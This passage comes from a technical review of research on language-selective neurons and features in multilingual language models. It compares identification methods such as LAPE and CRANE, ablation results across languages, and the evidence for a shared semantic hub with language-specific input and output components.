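In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, any two of the six languages share between 21 and 93 of the 2,000 neurons selected for each, which is less than 5%. Because the method always selects 2,000 neurons per language, it cannot show whether English has fewer selective neurons than other languages. Kojima and colleagues also search a larger pool than Tang and colleagues, counting 1.36 million units in the smallest Llama-2 rather than 352,000.

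*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces firing rates with the whole distribution of a neuron's activation values in each language. For each pair of languages, the method measures the area their distributions share, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). It then splits the languages into the two groups whose distributions overlap least, and selects the neuron if every pair of languages across the split has very little overlap. It assigns the neuron to the smaller group, which may be a single language.

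This method can find a neuron that fires on nearly every token but much more strongly in Japanese. It can also find neurons distinguished by negative values in one language. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons it selects have a negative average activation on English text. LAPE finds just 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. At least part of this shortage therefore comes from how LAPE counts activations.

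The two methods also differ on Chinese. Of the neurons that the new method links to Chinese, 93.3% belong to a group of languages rather than to Chinese alone, and 57.6% belong to the pair of Chinese and Japanese. Across the same seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selects 4,587 neurons and the new method selects 2,972 for single languages, but only 989 neurons are in both sets.

LAPE's results also depend on where activation is measured. In Llama models, a neuron's contribution to the hidden state depends on a gate multiplied by a second value. LAPE uses only the gate, which is positive about a quarter of the time, at rates that differ a lot between languages. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so its sign would do little to help LAPE distinguish languages, even though the next part of the network receives the product.

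Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied LAPE to features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and it often corresponds to one concept more closely than a neuron does. Andrylie and colleagues required a feature to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and to be less than half as active in any other language. Out of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 met these criteria for one of 15 languages.

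Automatic descriptions of these features show that the group is mixed. Some English features respond to conversational fragments, and others to the structure of formal writing. Two Korean features have descriptions about King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet, and a Thai one has the description "Thailand". These descriptions come from the examples that activate a feature most strongly, so they can make a feature seem to represent content, which would belong in a hub. But a feature that is active in 98% of Thai examples must also respond to a lot of Thai text that has nothing to do with the country.

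### Both ends of the model, or only the last layers

If a model has a shared semantic hub, it needs language-specific components for input as well as output, so the early layers are a useful place to check. In *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) looked for language-selective neurons in BLOOM using 100 Bible verses in several languages. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the similarity between different verses in the same language. They counted a neuron as selective for a language if its contribution for that language was more than two standard deviations above its average across languages. Most of these neurons were in the first and last few layers.

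In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) ran LAPE on 21 languages in newer models and got a different result. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, language-selective neurons are concentrated in layers 17 to 28. The first half of the model has few, with small peaks around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9.

| Study | Models | Languages | Where selective units concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
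| Tang and colleagues | Llama-2 70B | 7 | first and last layers |
| Kojima and colleagues | XGLM, BLOOM, Llama-2 | 6 | first and last few layers |
| Zeng and colleagues | BLOOM | 9 | first and last few layers |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama-3.1, Mistral-Nemo, Aya Expanse | 21 | later layers |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 | 15 | middle to late layers (features) |

The studies that find few selective neurons in the early layers used newer models, but they also compared more languages. An early neuron that responds to word pieces common in French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian looks selective if the test includes only French and Spanish from this group. If all four are included, the neuron fires too evenly across languages to count as selective. Gurgurov and colleagues found heavy sharing within language families. For example, 290 neurons count as selective for both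 Swedish and Danish, about three quarters of each language's total. Because the models and the languages changed together, the comparison cannot show which change explains why these studies found so few selective neurons in the early layers.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This provides a separate check because researchers can see which experts a language uses without setting a threshold on individual neurons. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that experts specialise by language in the early and late layers, most clearly in the last ones, while languages share experts in the middle layers.

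Every one of these studies finds language-selective neurons late in the model, so the evidence for output spokes is solid. The evidence for input spokes built from such neurons is weaker, but this isn't a serious problem for the hub hypothesis, because attention and neurons that respond to a whole family of languages can also help convert the input. The stored vectors for words with the same meaning may also be similar before the first layer processes them.

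Andrylie and colleagues also found evidence that languages share representations in the middle layers, though the pattern is not neat. Features active in 9 to 15 of their 15 languages appear in the early to middle layers, while features active in two to eight languages appear later, much like those that respond to only one.

### Script or language

A neuron that is active on Hindi text and inactive on English text may be responding to the Hindi language or just to the Devanagari script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated the two by converting text in non-Latin scripts to Latin letters while keeping the words and their order the same. They then used LAPE to select neurons and sparse autoencoder features separately for the original and romanised text, and compared the two sets.

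Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two sets of units by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 that share 46 have a similarity of 0.30. The sets for the original and romanised versions of a language usually had a similarity below 0.3. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. The units for romanised text also had close to zero overlap with those for English.

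Verma and colleagues found that shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect than romanising the text. Languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, often kept an overlap above 0.7. Most selective units therefore seem to respond more to characters and words than to grammar. However, romanisation also replaces nearly all of a text's tokens, so the effects of script and token identity are hard to separate in this experiment.

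The separation continues well past the first layers, so token identity can't fully explain it. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between neurons for original and romanised text peaks at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16. That is still far above the overlap of about 0.005 expected by chance for two sets that each hold 1% of a layer's neurons. A linear model also predicts a language's family, syntax and sound system better from the activations of neurons common to both scripts than from those of neurons tied to one script.

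Some other recordings also show that script matters. Gurgurov and colleagues found 681 selective neurons for Chinese, 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan, notably more than for languages in Latin script. These neurons overlapped little with those of Latin-script languages. Chinese and Japanese share neurons, which fits the same pattern.

Verma and colleagues conclude that multilingual models do not merge languages into one internal language. Their recordings are weak evidence for that, because LAPE discards every neuron that is about equally active in all languages, which would include a hub's own neurons. The larger models in the study, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, translate romanised text substantially better than the small ones, but their selective units for the two scripts are just as separate. A hub with a different spoke for each script would produce this pattern. Hindi would need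 separate input spokes for Devanagari and Latin letters. It would also need two output spokes, because a model that reads romanised Hindi also predicts more romanised Hindi.

The result suggests that spokes may follow writing systems rather than languages. If so, removing "the Hindi neurons" found with Devanagari text may leave romanised Hindi largely intact, and an experimenter who tested only Devanagari would overestimate how much of the model's Hindi ability was lost.

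### Changes with training and scale

Researchers disagree about whether models become more or less language-selective as they grow. Zeng and colleagues compared saved versions of BLOOM from different points in its training. Using verses that all differ in meaning, they measured how much more similar activations are for two verses in the same language than for two in different languages. This gap shrinks during training and is smaller in larger BLOOM models, which range from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The number of selective neurons also falls during training. Llama-2 shows similar effects of size.

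The falling number of neurons may partly reflect the threshold used to count them. The tests of BLOOM used nine languages and a threshold of 2 standard deviations. A neuron that responds to one language and equally weakly to the other eight scores √8, or 2.83, and passes. A neuron that responds equally to two of the nine scores √3.5, or 1.87, and fails. So if Spanish and Portuguese come to share neurons during training, those neurons drop out of the count for both languages, even though they still distinguish the two from Arabic. Spanish and Portuguese do have the fewest selective neurons in the finished model, with 7,182 and 8,865. The shrinking gap in similarity is better evidence because it involves no threshold.

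Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts rather than particular languages. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they found the 500 neurons in BLOOM-560M whose activity best predicted that a sentence contained the concept. They repeated the search in each language with translated sentences. Early in training, the neurons found for a concept mostly differ between languages. By the end, any two languages share about one sixth of them, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. The overlap is greatest in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

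They also trained a classifier to identify the language from a single hidden state. When the model had been trained for 1,000 steps, the classifier did well at every layer. By 400,000 steps, its accuracy had dropped to 57% at the first layer, and it dipped again in the middle layers before recovering from layer 15 onwards. The model had evidently learned to keep language identity prominent mainly where it selects output words. But five sixths of each language's top concept neurons still differ from those of other languages, so a shared mechanism for concepts is at best partial in this model.

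*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on six languages. It counts a neuron as active if removing it would noticeably change the model's output representation, which is closer to testing whether the model uses the neuron than measuring its firing rate would be. Within a series, newer generations have more neurons that are active in all six languages relative to the rest, and this ratio correlates strongly with multilingual test scores (0.92 on average). But the comparison group, labelled "exclusive" neurons, includes every neuron that is not active in all six, so a neuron that served five languages would count as exclusive to each of them. Newer generations also differ in their training data, so the trend is not purely an effect of scale.

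Tang and colleagues report that in larger models, selective neurons are more likely to belong to a single language than to two or more. This seems to contradict the findings above, but LAPE always takes the most selective 1% of neurons. The extra neurons in a larger model could make that 1% more specific to single languages, while the other 99% became more alike across languages. The studies would then be describing different parts of the same model.

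Training data also affect how much a model separates languages. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) finds that further training on balanced Hebrew and English text reduces the number of experts that favour one language, and almost eliminates them in one version of Nvidia's Nemotron. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that models with only 87 million parameters keep English and Chinese largely apart early in training, but it makes no claim about larger models.

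These studies suggest that training moves a model towards shared processing without removing its selective neurons. A model with a hub should develop this way, because it keeps its spokes however much processing it shares. If the model were moving towards separate stores, its concept neurons should become less shared during training.

### Thresholds, language sets and use

The number of selective neurons found in a model depends heavily on how the researcher chooses to count them. The 23,000 neurons in Llama-2 follow directly from the decision to keep 1%. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) instead counts a neuron as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations occur in Tamil-script passages. By this rule, Google's Gemma 4 31B has 177,434 such neurons. The paper notes that the measure does not show that a model knows a language or that a neuron is used only for that language.

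The choice of languages matters just as much, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. If we add Portuguese to the worked example and the neuron fires on 55% of Portuguese tokens, its LAPE rises from 0.70 to 1.09 nats, out of a new maximum of 1.39. The same neuron no longer looks specific to French. Zeng and colleagues' rule is even more sensitive to the choice of languages. With five languages, the highest possible score is exactly 2 standard deviations, so no neuron could exceed the threshold.

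One neuron can also serve several functions. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) finds that neurons selective for a language partly overlap with those selective for the associated culture. Features are more selective than neurons, but not perfectly so. Andrylie and colleagues describe a Turkish feature that also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese feature that activates strongly on parts of Bulgarian words.

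Most importantly, a neuron's activity does not prove that the model uses it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons that perfectly separate Arabic from other languages in an antonym task, but finds no single neuron that controls the output language. *Language Unalignability* (2026) finds that activations for Yami, an Austronesian language, group it with other Austronesian and low-resource languages, but that neurons chosen by a LAPE-style method were still not a workable target for improving translation. The paper raises the possibility that LAPE picks neurons that mark which language is present rather than ones that help the model translate it, though its experiments neither confirm nor rule this out.

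Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that selecting neurons by activity confuses a neuron's preference for a language with its importance to that language. They propose defining language-specific neurons by functional necessity instead.

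## Ablation of neurons selective for one language

Ablation directly tests Le and Li's definition. The strongest evidence against a single shared space is the damage matrices from these experiments, which show how removing each language's neurons affects predictions in every language. In the clearest cases, removing one language's neurons ruins the model's predictions in that language and barely affects the others. On some other tests, though, removing language-selective neurons makes hardly any difference.

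### Perplexity and written answers in Llama-2

Tang and colleagues zeroed the activations of the neurons that LAPE assigns to each language. They measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all newer than September 2022 so that the model could not have trained on it. In the smallest Llama-2, the matrix of perplexity increases is close to diagonal, so removing a language's neurons mostly affects that language. The main exception is Chinese and Japanese, which share many selective neurons, and removing either language's set also harms the other. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 show similar patterns. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* also reports small effects off the diagonal, and a negligible effect from removing random neurons.

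Changes in perplexity are hard to compare between languages because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If the loss rises by one nat, perplexity rises from 5 to 13.6 in one language and from 20 to 54.4 in another. The second increase is four times as large, even though the correct tokens have become less probable by the same average factor in both languages.

Tang and colleagues also tested the largest Llama-2 on open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The damage was much less selective on this test. Removing the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50, but it also lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29. The table shows the points lost in each language, with negative numbers for improvements.

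| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
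| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |

On average, a language loses 1.39 points when its own neurons are removed and 0.63 points when another language's neurons are removed. Removing the Spanish neurons lowers the French score more than the Spanish score, and removing the Japanese neurons lowers the Chinese score more than the Japanese score. Removing random neurons has almost no effect on average, so the losses in other languages are probably real.

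Part of the difference may come from the tests. In a perplexity test, the model always predicts each token from the correct preceding text. When it writes an answer, it continues from its own earlier words, so a slight weakness in a language can build up over a few hundred tokens.

Tang and colleagues give one example of a damaged answer. They ask the model, in simplified Chinese, to imagine being a climber at the top of Mount Everest and to describe the emotions and the view. With the neurons for simplified Chinese turned off, the model writes in traditional characters that it is a climber who has reached the summit. It repeats this in English, then goes back to traditional characters to describe the climber's excitement, with Latin letters replacing two characters of the mountain's name.

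The model evidently understood the question, and its answer stays on topic, but it lost the ability to keep to the right script and language, as we would expect from damage to an output spoke. This is only one example, and the scores don't show how typical it is, because GPT-4 seems to penalise answers in the wrong language very little. The undamaged model answers Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time, yet its Indonesian score (4.16) is almost as high as its French score.

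### CRANE and the LangSpec-F1 score

Le and Li removed the neurons that LAPE selects in the smallest Llama-2 model, then tested the model on multiple-choice questions instead of running text. They used MMLU, a set of exam questions, for English; C-Eval, a similar set, for Chinese; and Belebele, a reading test, for Vietnamese. They compared LAPE with their own method, CRANE, and with random selection, removing the same number of neurons each time.

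CRANE chooses neurons by their contribution to the output. It distributes the model's output score backwards through the layers, keeping the total constant, so that each neuron receives a share. Repeating this over many texts in a language gives a distribution of shares for each neuron. CRANE calculates the distribution's kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts give the neuron an unusually large or small share. CRANE selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others. Le and Li treat the selected neurons only as candidates and use ablation to test whether the model depends on them.

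To summarise the damage, they define a score called LangSpec-F1. Let Δ be the drop in the target language's score, D the largest drop in any other language and S the target's original score. Improvements count as drops of zero. Then

precision = Δ / (Δ + D)

recall = Δ / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CRANE's Vietnamese neurons give the best result on these benchmarks. Removing them lowers the Vietnamese score from 0.3722 to 0.2233, so Δ is 0.1489. Among the other languages, English drops the most, from 0.4579 to 0.3517, so D is 0.1062. Precision is therefore 0.1489 / (0.1489 + 0.1062) = 0.584, and recall is 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.400. Their harmonic mean is 0.4747.

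| Neurons removed | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4579 | 0.3470 | 0.3722 | – |
| LAPE, English | 0.4576 | 0.3351 | 0.3711 | 0.0013 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.4589 | 0.3410 | 0.3778 | 0.0337 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.4553 | 0.3380 | 0.3833 | 0.0000 |
| CRANE, English | 0.3483 | 0.2801 | 0.2811 | 0.3328 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.4366 | 0.3314 | 0.3344 | 0.0779 |
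| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.3517 | 0.2816 | 0.2233 | 0.4747 |
| Random, for English | 0.4249 | 0.3180 | 0.3678 | 0.1270 |
| Random, for Chinese | 0.4375 | 0.3165 | 0.3600 | 0.1531 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 0.4486 | 0.3269 | 0.3600 | 0.0603 |

Removing the neurons LAPE identifies lowers no score by more than 1.2 percentage points, and removing its Vietnamese neurons slightly raises the Vietnamese score. Removing random neurons usually does more harm. CRANE does much better for English and Vietnamese, but its Chinese neurons score 0.0779, below the 0.1531 for random neurons. Removing CRANE's Chinese neurons lowers the Vietnamese score by 3.8 points and the Chinese score by only 1.6.

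LangSpec-F1 also gives high scores to indiscriminate damage. A mask that reduced all three benchmark scores to zero would get 0.62 for Vietnamese, well above CRANE's best result. Every question has four options, so a model that guesses should score about 0.25. Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons eliminates all of the model's above-chance performance in Vietnamese, but also two thirds of it in Chinese and half in English. The benchmarks also differ between languages, so some of these neurons may serve reading comprehension in general rather than Vietnamese.

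Le and Li then removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model, which was further trained for conversation. The damage was more selective there, with scores falling by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. Yet LangSpec-F1 was lower, at 0.4316, because the Vietnamese score fell by a smaller share of its original value.

The neurons CRANE identified as English-specific show a different pattern. Ablating them lowered the chat model's scores for open-ended answers by 2.0 points out of 10 in English, 2.4 in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese, so they were more important to Vietnamese than to English on this test. A shared space close to English could explain this, since some of the neurons selected for English would then belong to that space.

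### Near-zero damage to other languages

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found much stronger and more selective effects in three instruction-tuned models. They compared English Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Spanish and Chinese sentences from a translation corpus.

They measured the average size of each neuron's activation on each kind of text, ignoring its sign, and divided it by the sum for all four. A neuron that is equally active on everything gets a share of 25% for each. They left out the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, because removing those damages everything. For each kind of text, they then switched off the 2% of neurons with the highest shares, which is about 9,200 neurons in Mistral-7B. They defined the damage as

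damage = NLL without the selected neurons − NLL without the same number of random neurons

where NLL is the average negative log-likelihood in nats.

| Model | Average damage to the target | Average damage to the other kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

Raising the loss by 1.82 nats makes the correct token about 6 times less probable on average, and raising it by 3.37 nats makes it about 29 times less probable. The largest increase is in Mistral-7B, where turning off the Chinese-selective neurons raises the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English. Choosing uniformly among Mistral's roughly 33,000 tokens would give a total loss of 10.4 nats, so the model's Chinese predictions without these neurons are probably not much better than guesses.

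The negative averages mean that the selected neurons matter less to the other kinds of text than random neurons do, which makes sense because a random set includes neurons that serve every language. The paper also gives ratios of target damage to other damage as high as 595 to 1, but these are not very informative because the denominator is close to zero and positive and negative entries can cancel out.

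The four sets of neurons hardly overlap. Their Jaccard similarity is at most 0.0029, whereas it would be about 0.01 for two random sets of this size. The Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the last layers, which suggests that many of them help produce output.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with school subjects in English: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons have a share above 60% for one language or for code, but none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models has a share that high for any subject. Removing a subject's neurons lowers accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others. A simple classifier can still identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time.

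They conclude that dedicated neurons develop only where the training data already separates into groups with different tokens. This fits well with a hub-and-spoke model, in which spokes convert each language's own vocabulary to and from shared representations. But they measured damage by accuracy for subjects and by text prediction for languages, so the two results are not fully comparable.

### Mathematics without language-selective neurons

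Text prediction does not always reveal damage that matters for other tasks. Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models, with each set of neurons switched off, on 150 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems in English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the difference from removing random neurons in brackets.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
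|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 (+1.3) | 16.0 (−13.3) | 32.0 (−2.0) |
| Code | 18.7 (−17.3) | 5.3 (−24.0) | 18.0 (−16.0) |
| Spanish | 32.0 (−4.0) | 29.3 (0.0) | 30.7 (−3.3) |
| Chinese | 34.7 (−1.3) | 19.3 (−10.0) | 34.7 (+0.7) |

Ablating the code neurons has the largest effect in all three models, although the problems contain no code, so these neurons evidently also contribute to mathematics. In Qwen and Mistral, ablating the English neurons has little effect, even though the problems are in English.

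The most surprising result about language separation is in Llama, where removing the Chinese neurons leaves the score on English problems 10 points lower than removing random neurons does. Llama's damage matrix doesn't predict this loss, since the average damage to other kinds of text is slightly below zero. If the loss is real, some neurons that appear selective for Chinese also contribute to reasoning in English.

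Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much Chinese mathematics was in each model's training data. If so, we would expect Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to lose the most, but it loses only 1.3 points. The result may also be partly noise. With 150 problems, a 10-point difference is about two standard errors, and the comparison uses only one random set of neurons. In Qwen, removing random neurons raised the score by 5.3 points.

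### Removing language features

A neuron can serve several functions, so removing it may do more than remove a language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, removed sparse autoencoder features instead. For each language, they ranked the features by their average activation in that language minus their average activation in nine others, and chose the top two. They removed each feature by deleting the part of the hidden state that lies along its direction:

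new hidden state = x − (d · x) d

where x is the original hidden state and d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1.

In two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, removing these features at a single layer raised the loss on text in the target language much more than on other text. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately. For Spanish and Japanese text, the increase was about equal to that sum. The loss on Spanish text rose noticeably in six layers where one of the French features was also among the top two for Spanish.

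*LangFIR (2026)* repeated this test on Llama 3.1 8B with features chosen by a different method. It again found substantial damage only in the target language, mostly in later layers. Removing the English features had almost no effect. Andrylie and colleagues also report that suppressing language-selective features raises perplexity mainly in the target language.

These results are compatible with a shared space. In the made-up example of an English sentence at (10, 2, 1) and its Chinese translation at (10, −2, 1), setting the language coordinate to zero turns both into (10, 0, 1). This preserves the meaning but removes the information about which language to write in. If the model then defaults to English, its predictions will be terrible for Chinese text and barely change for English text.

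This could also explain why removing English features has so little effect, since a default language may not need a marker. *LangFIR* suggests instead that information about English is spread over many features that also represent general concepts. Both explanations may be partly right.

Deng and colleagues have some evidence that their features mark the language of the context. They measured the activation of a Spanish feature on Korean and French nouns, with and without a Spanish sentence before the noun. The Spanish context increased the feature's activation, especially in later layers, and decreased the activation of the feature for the noun's own language. This would be expected if the Spanish feature tracked which language to continue in, but not if it only detected Spanish words.

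### Why the studies disagree

The apparent conflict between Tang and colleagues' results and those of Le and Li may come mostly from their different tests. Both groups removed the neurons LAPE identified from the smallest Llama-2 model. Predicting Vietnamese text requires the model to produce Vietnamese words, while answering a multiple-choice question in Vietnamese only requires it to read Vietnamese and choose an option. If LAPE mostly finds neurons that help produce a language, removing them should harm text prediction but not multiple-choice performance, which is what happened.

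Alternatively, the benchmarks may have been too hard to detect moderate damage. The undamaged model scored only 12 points above chance in Vietnamese and 10 in Chinese. CRANE's results show that the tests can detect severe damage, but a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

Armstrong and colleagues cite Le and Li's result as evidence that LAPE's neurons are not functionally necessary, and contrast it with the large losses in their own experiments. But those losses are in text prediction, where LAPE's neurons matter too. Their mathematics results show that tests of text prediction and question answering can give very different results. A set of neurons can be necessary for predicting text but not for answering questions, so a claim of functional necessity needs to specify the function.

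The studies also removed very different proportions of neurons. In the largest Llama-2, Tang and colleagues switched off between 0.22% and 0.27% of the neurons for each language other than English. Armstrong and colleagues switched off 2%, about eight times as much. In their study, removing only 0.5% still did considerable damage to Mistral in Chinese (6.09 nats), but much less to Qwen (0.57 nats). The number of neurons removed therefore matters more in some models than in others.

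The selection method can also determine whether a language seems to have its own neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that removing LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage to English, while removing the English neurons its own method selected did 1.47 nats of damage. Removing its Chinese neurons did only 0.01 nats of damage to Chinese, but removing the neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese did 1.24. Little damage from removing a language's own neurons may therefore mean that the model uses the same neurons for a group of languages.

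This study replaced each neuron's activation with its average in the other languages instead of setting it to zero. That keeps the activation within its usual range, so the later layers are less likely to fail simply because they received an unusual input. The researchers checked that this choice did not disadvantage the older methods.

Removing random neurons is a useful control for the number removed, but not for their activity, because neurons selected for Spanish are active on Spanish text by design and random neurons may hardly be active. A stricter control would be to remove neurons that are just as active on Spanish text but also active on English. If this harmed performance on Spanish as much, the Spanish-selective neurons would have no special importance for Spanish, though they would still be less important for English.

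### Input spokes, output spokes or separate stores

As the toy case showed, a diagonal damage matrix counts against a model in which everything is shared. But it is equally consistent with a shared hub and with separate stores for each language, because losing either of a language's spokes produces the same pattern of damage as losing its store.

Removing neurons from different parts of the model helps distinguish these cases. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, did this in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama-2. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the output of its layer, and selected neurons that were important for every text in a language. They divided the layers into three groups and tested the models in English and five other languages. The table shows the change in score, in points.

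| Layers with neurons removed | Test | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Reading comprehension | −0.5 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Middle | Reading comprehension | −15.9 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| Last | Reading comprehension | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Last | Summarising | 0.0 | −1.1 | +0.3 | −1.5 |

The early layers behave like input spokes into a space close to English, because damaging them makes the models worse at reading other languages and has little effect on English. In Vicuna, the middle layers behave like a hub, because damaging them causes similar losses in English and the other languages. Mistral fits the hub pattern less well, because its losses in other languages are more than twice as large as in English.

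These results have two weaknesses. The selection rule requires a neuron to be important for one language but doesn't require it to be unimportant for the others, so some of the neurons removed from the middle layers may be shared. Zhao and colleagues also used the Chinese version of the reading test to choose the boundaries between the layer groups, which may have made the pattern look clearer than it is.

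This study provides surprisingly weak evidence for output spokes. Removing neurons from the last layers hardly affects summaries, whereas removing the selected neurons from all layers reduces Vicuna's average summary score in four languages from 26.6 to 0.37. In the test on the last layers, Zhao and colleagues spared neurons associated with English, so they may have left intact much of what the model uses to produce output.

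*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* looks for input and output neurons more directly. Tezuka and Inoue chose neurons in layers 1 to 20 that move a language's hidden states towards the shared space, and neurons in layers 21 to 32 that move them back towards the language's own region. They switched off the top 1,000 of each kind separately, about 0.2% of all neurons each time.

Without the input neurons, Llama-3 8B largely lost the extra similarity between translations in its middle layers. On questions it had originally answered well, its score for overlap with the correct answer, initially about 0.65, fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but only by 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Removing random neurons changed the score by at most 0.04.

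The order of these losses is odd because Italian and Dutch start out closer to English than Japanese and Korean do, so they should need less conversion. But most of the input neurons are not specific to one language. Italian and Dutch share most of theirs, and switching off one language's input neurons changes another language's hidden states about as much as switching off its own. Much of the input conversion in this study therefore uses shared components.

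The output neurons are more language-specific. Removing one language's output neurons has little effect on the hidden states of another unless the two languages are close. Llama-3 often produced gibberish without them, but it sometimes gave a coherent, relevant answer in the wrong language. Mistral answered an Italian question in English, and Aya Expanse answered some Japanese questions in Chinese. Tezuka and Inoue judged these answers themselves, using machine translation for the languages they did not know, and do not report how often the models answered coherently in the wrong language. Gurgurov and colleagues likewise found that Llama-3.1-8B falls back on other languages as they switch off the neurons for a growing number of widely used languages.

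A relevant answer in another language suggests that the model can still read the question and find the answer. The toy case predicts this result when an output spoke fails. The result is hard to explain if the removed neurons held the only copy of the knowledge needed to answer.

### The missing cross-language test

None of these studies removes one language's neurons and then scores the model's answers when the question is in that language and the answer must be in another, or the reverse. The closest example is a demonstration by Tang and colleagues. They turned off the Spanish neurons in the largest Llama-2, boosted its Chinese neurons, and asked it in Spanish how to improve time management. It gave a fluent, relevant answer in Chinese, apart from the English word "Time" at the start. The Spanish neurons were evidently not essential for reading the question. But this is one simple question,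 and the model could easily have learned about time management from Chinese or English text.

*Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation (2021)* assigned neurons in a translation model to pairs of languages during training. Erasing half of the neurons specific to one pair made translation between those two languages much worse but only slightly affected other pairs. Because each set of neurons belongs to a pair, this ablation, too, does not show whether the model lost the ability to read one language or to write the other.

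With little change, the multiple-choice tests could show whether a model still understands Vietnamese without its Vietnamese neurons. Belebele has the same passages and questions in 122 language variants, so an experimenter could combine a Vietnamese passage with an English question and English options, or the reverse. Because the answer is a single letter, the damaged model would not have to read its own output. Translating single words from English into Vietnamese would test whether the model can still produce the language. To rule out a separate store, the experimenter would also need facts that the model had learned only from Vietnamese text.

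## Ablation of shared neurons and of neurons that carry content

If a model has a shared hub, it should lose a concept in every language when the components that hold that concept are removed. If it stores knowledge separately for each language, it should be possible to remove a fact in one language and leave it intact in another. Researchers have tested both predictions and found some support for each.

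### Neurons that every language needs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues removed the neurons that are active in all six of their languages and measured how much perplexity rose in each language. They then did the same with each language's "exclusive" neurons, meaning the active ones outside the shared set. Each group makes up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. To compare them neuron for neuron, they calculated

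importance = (rise without shared neurons / number of shared neurons) / (rise without exclusive neurons / number of exclusive neurons)

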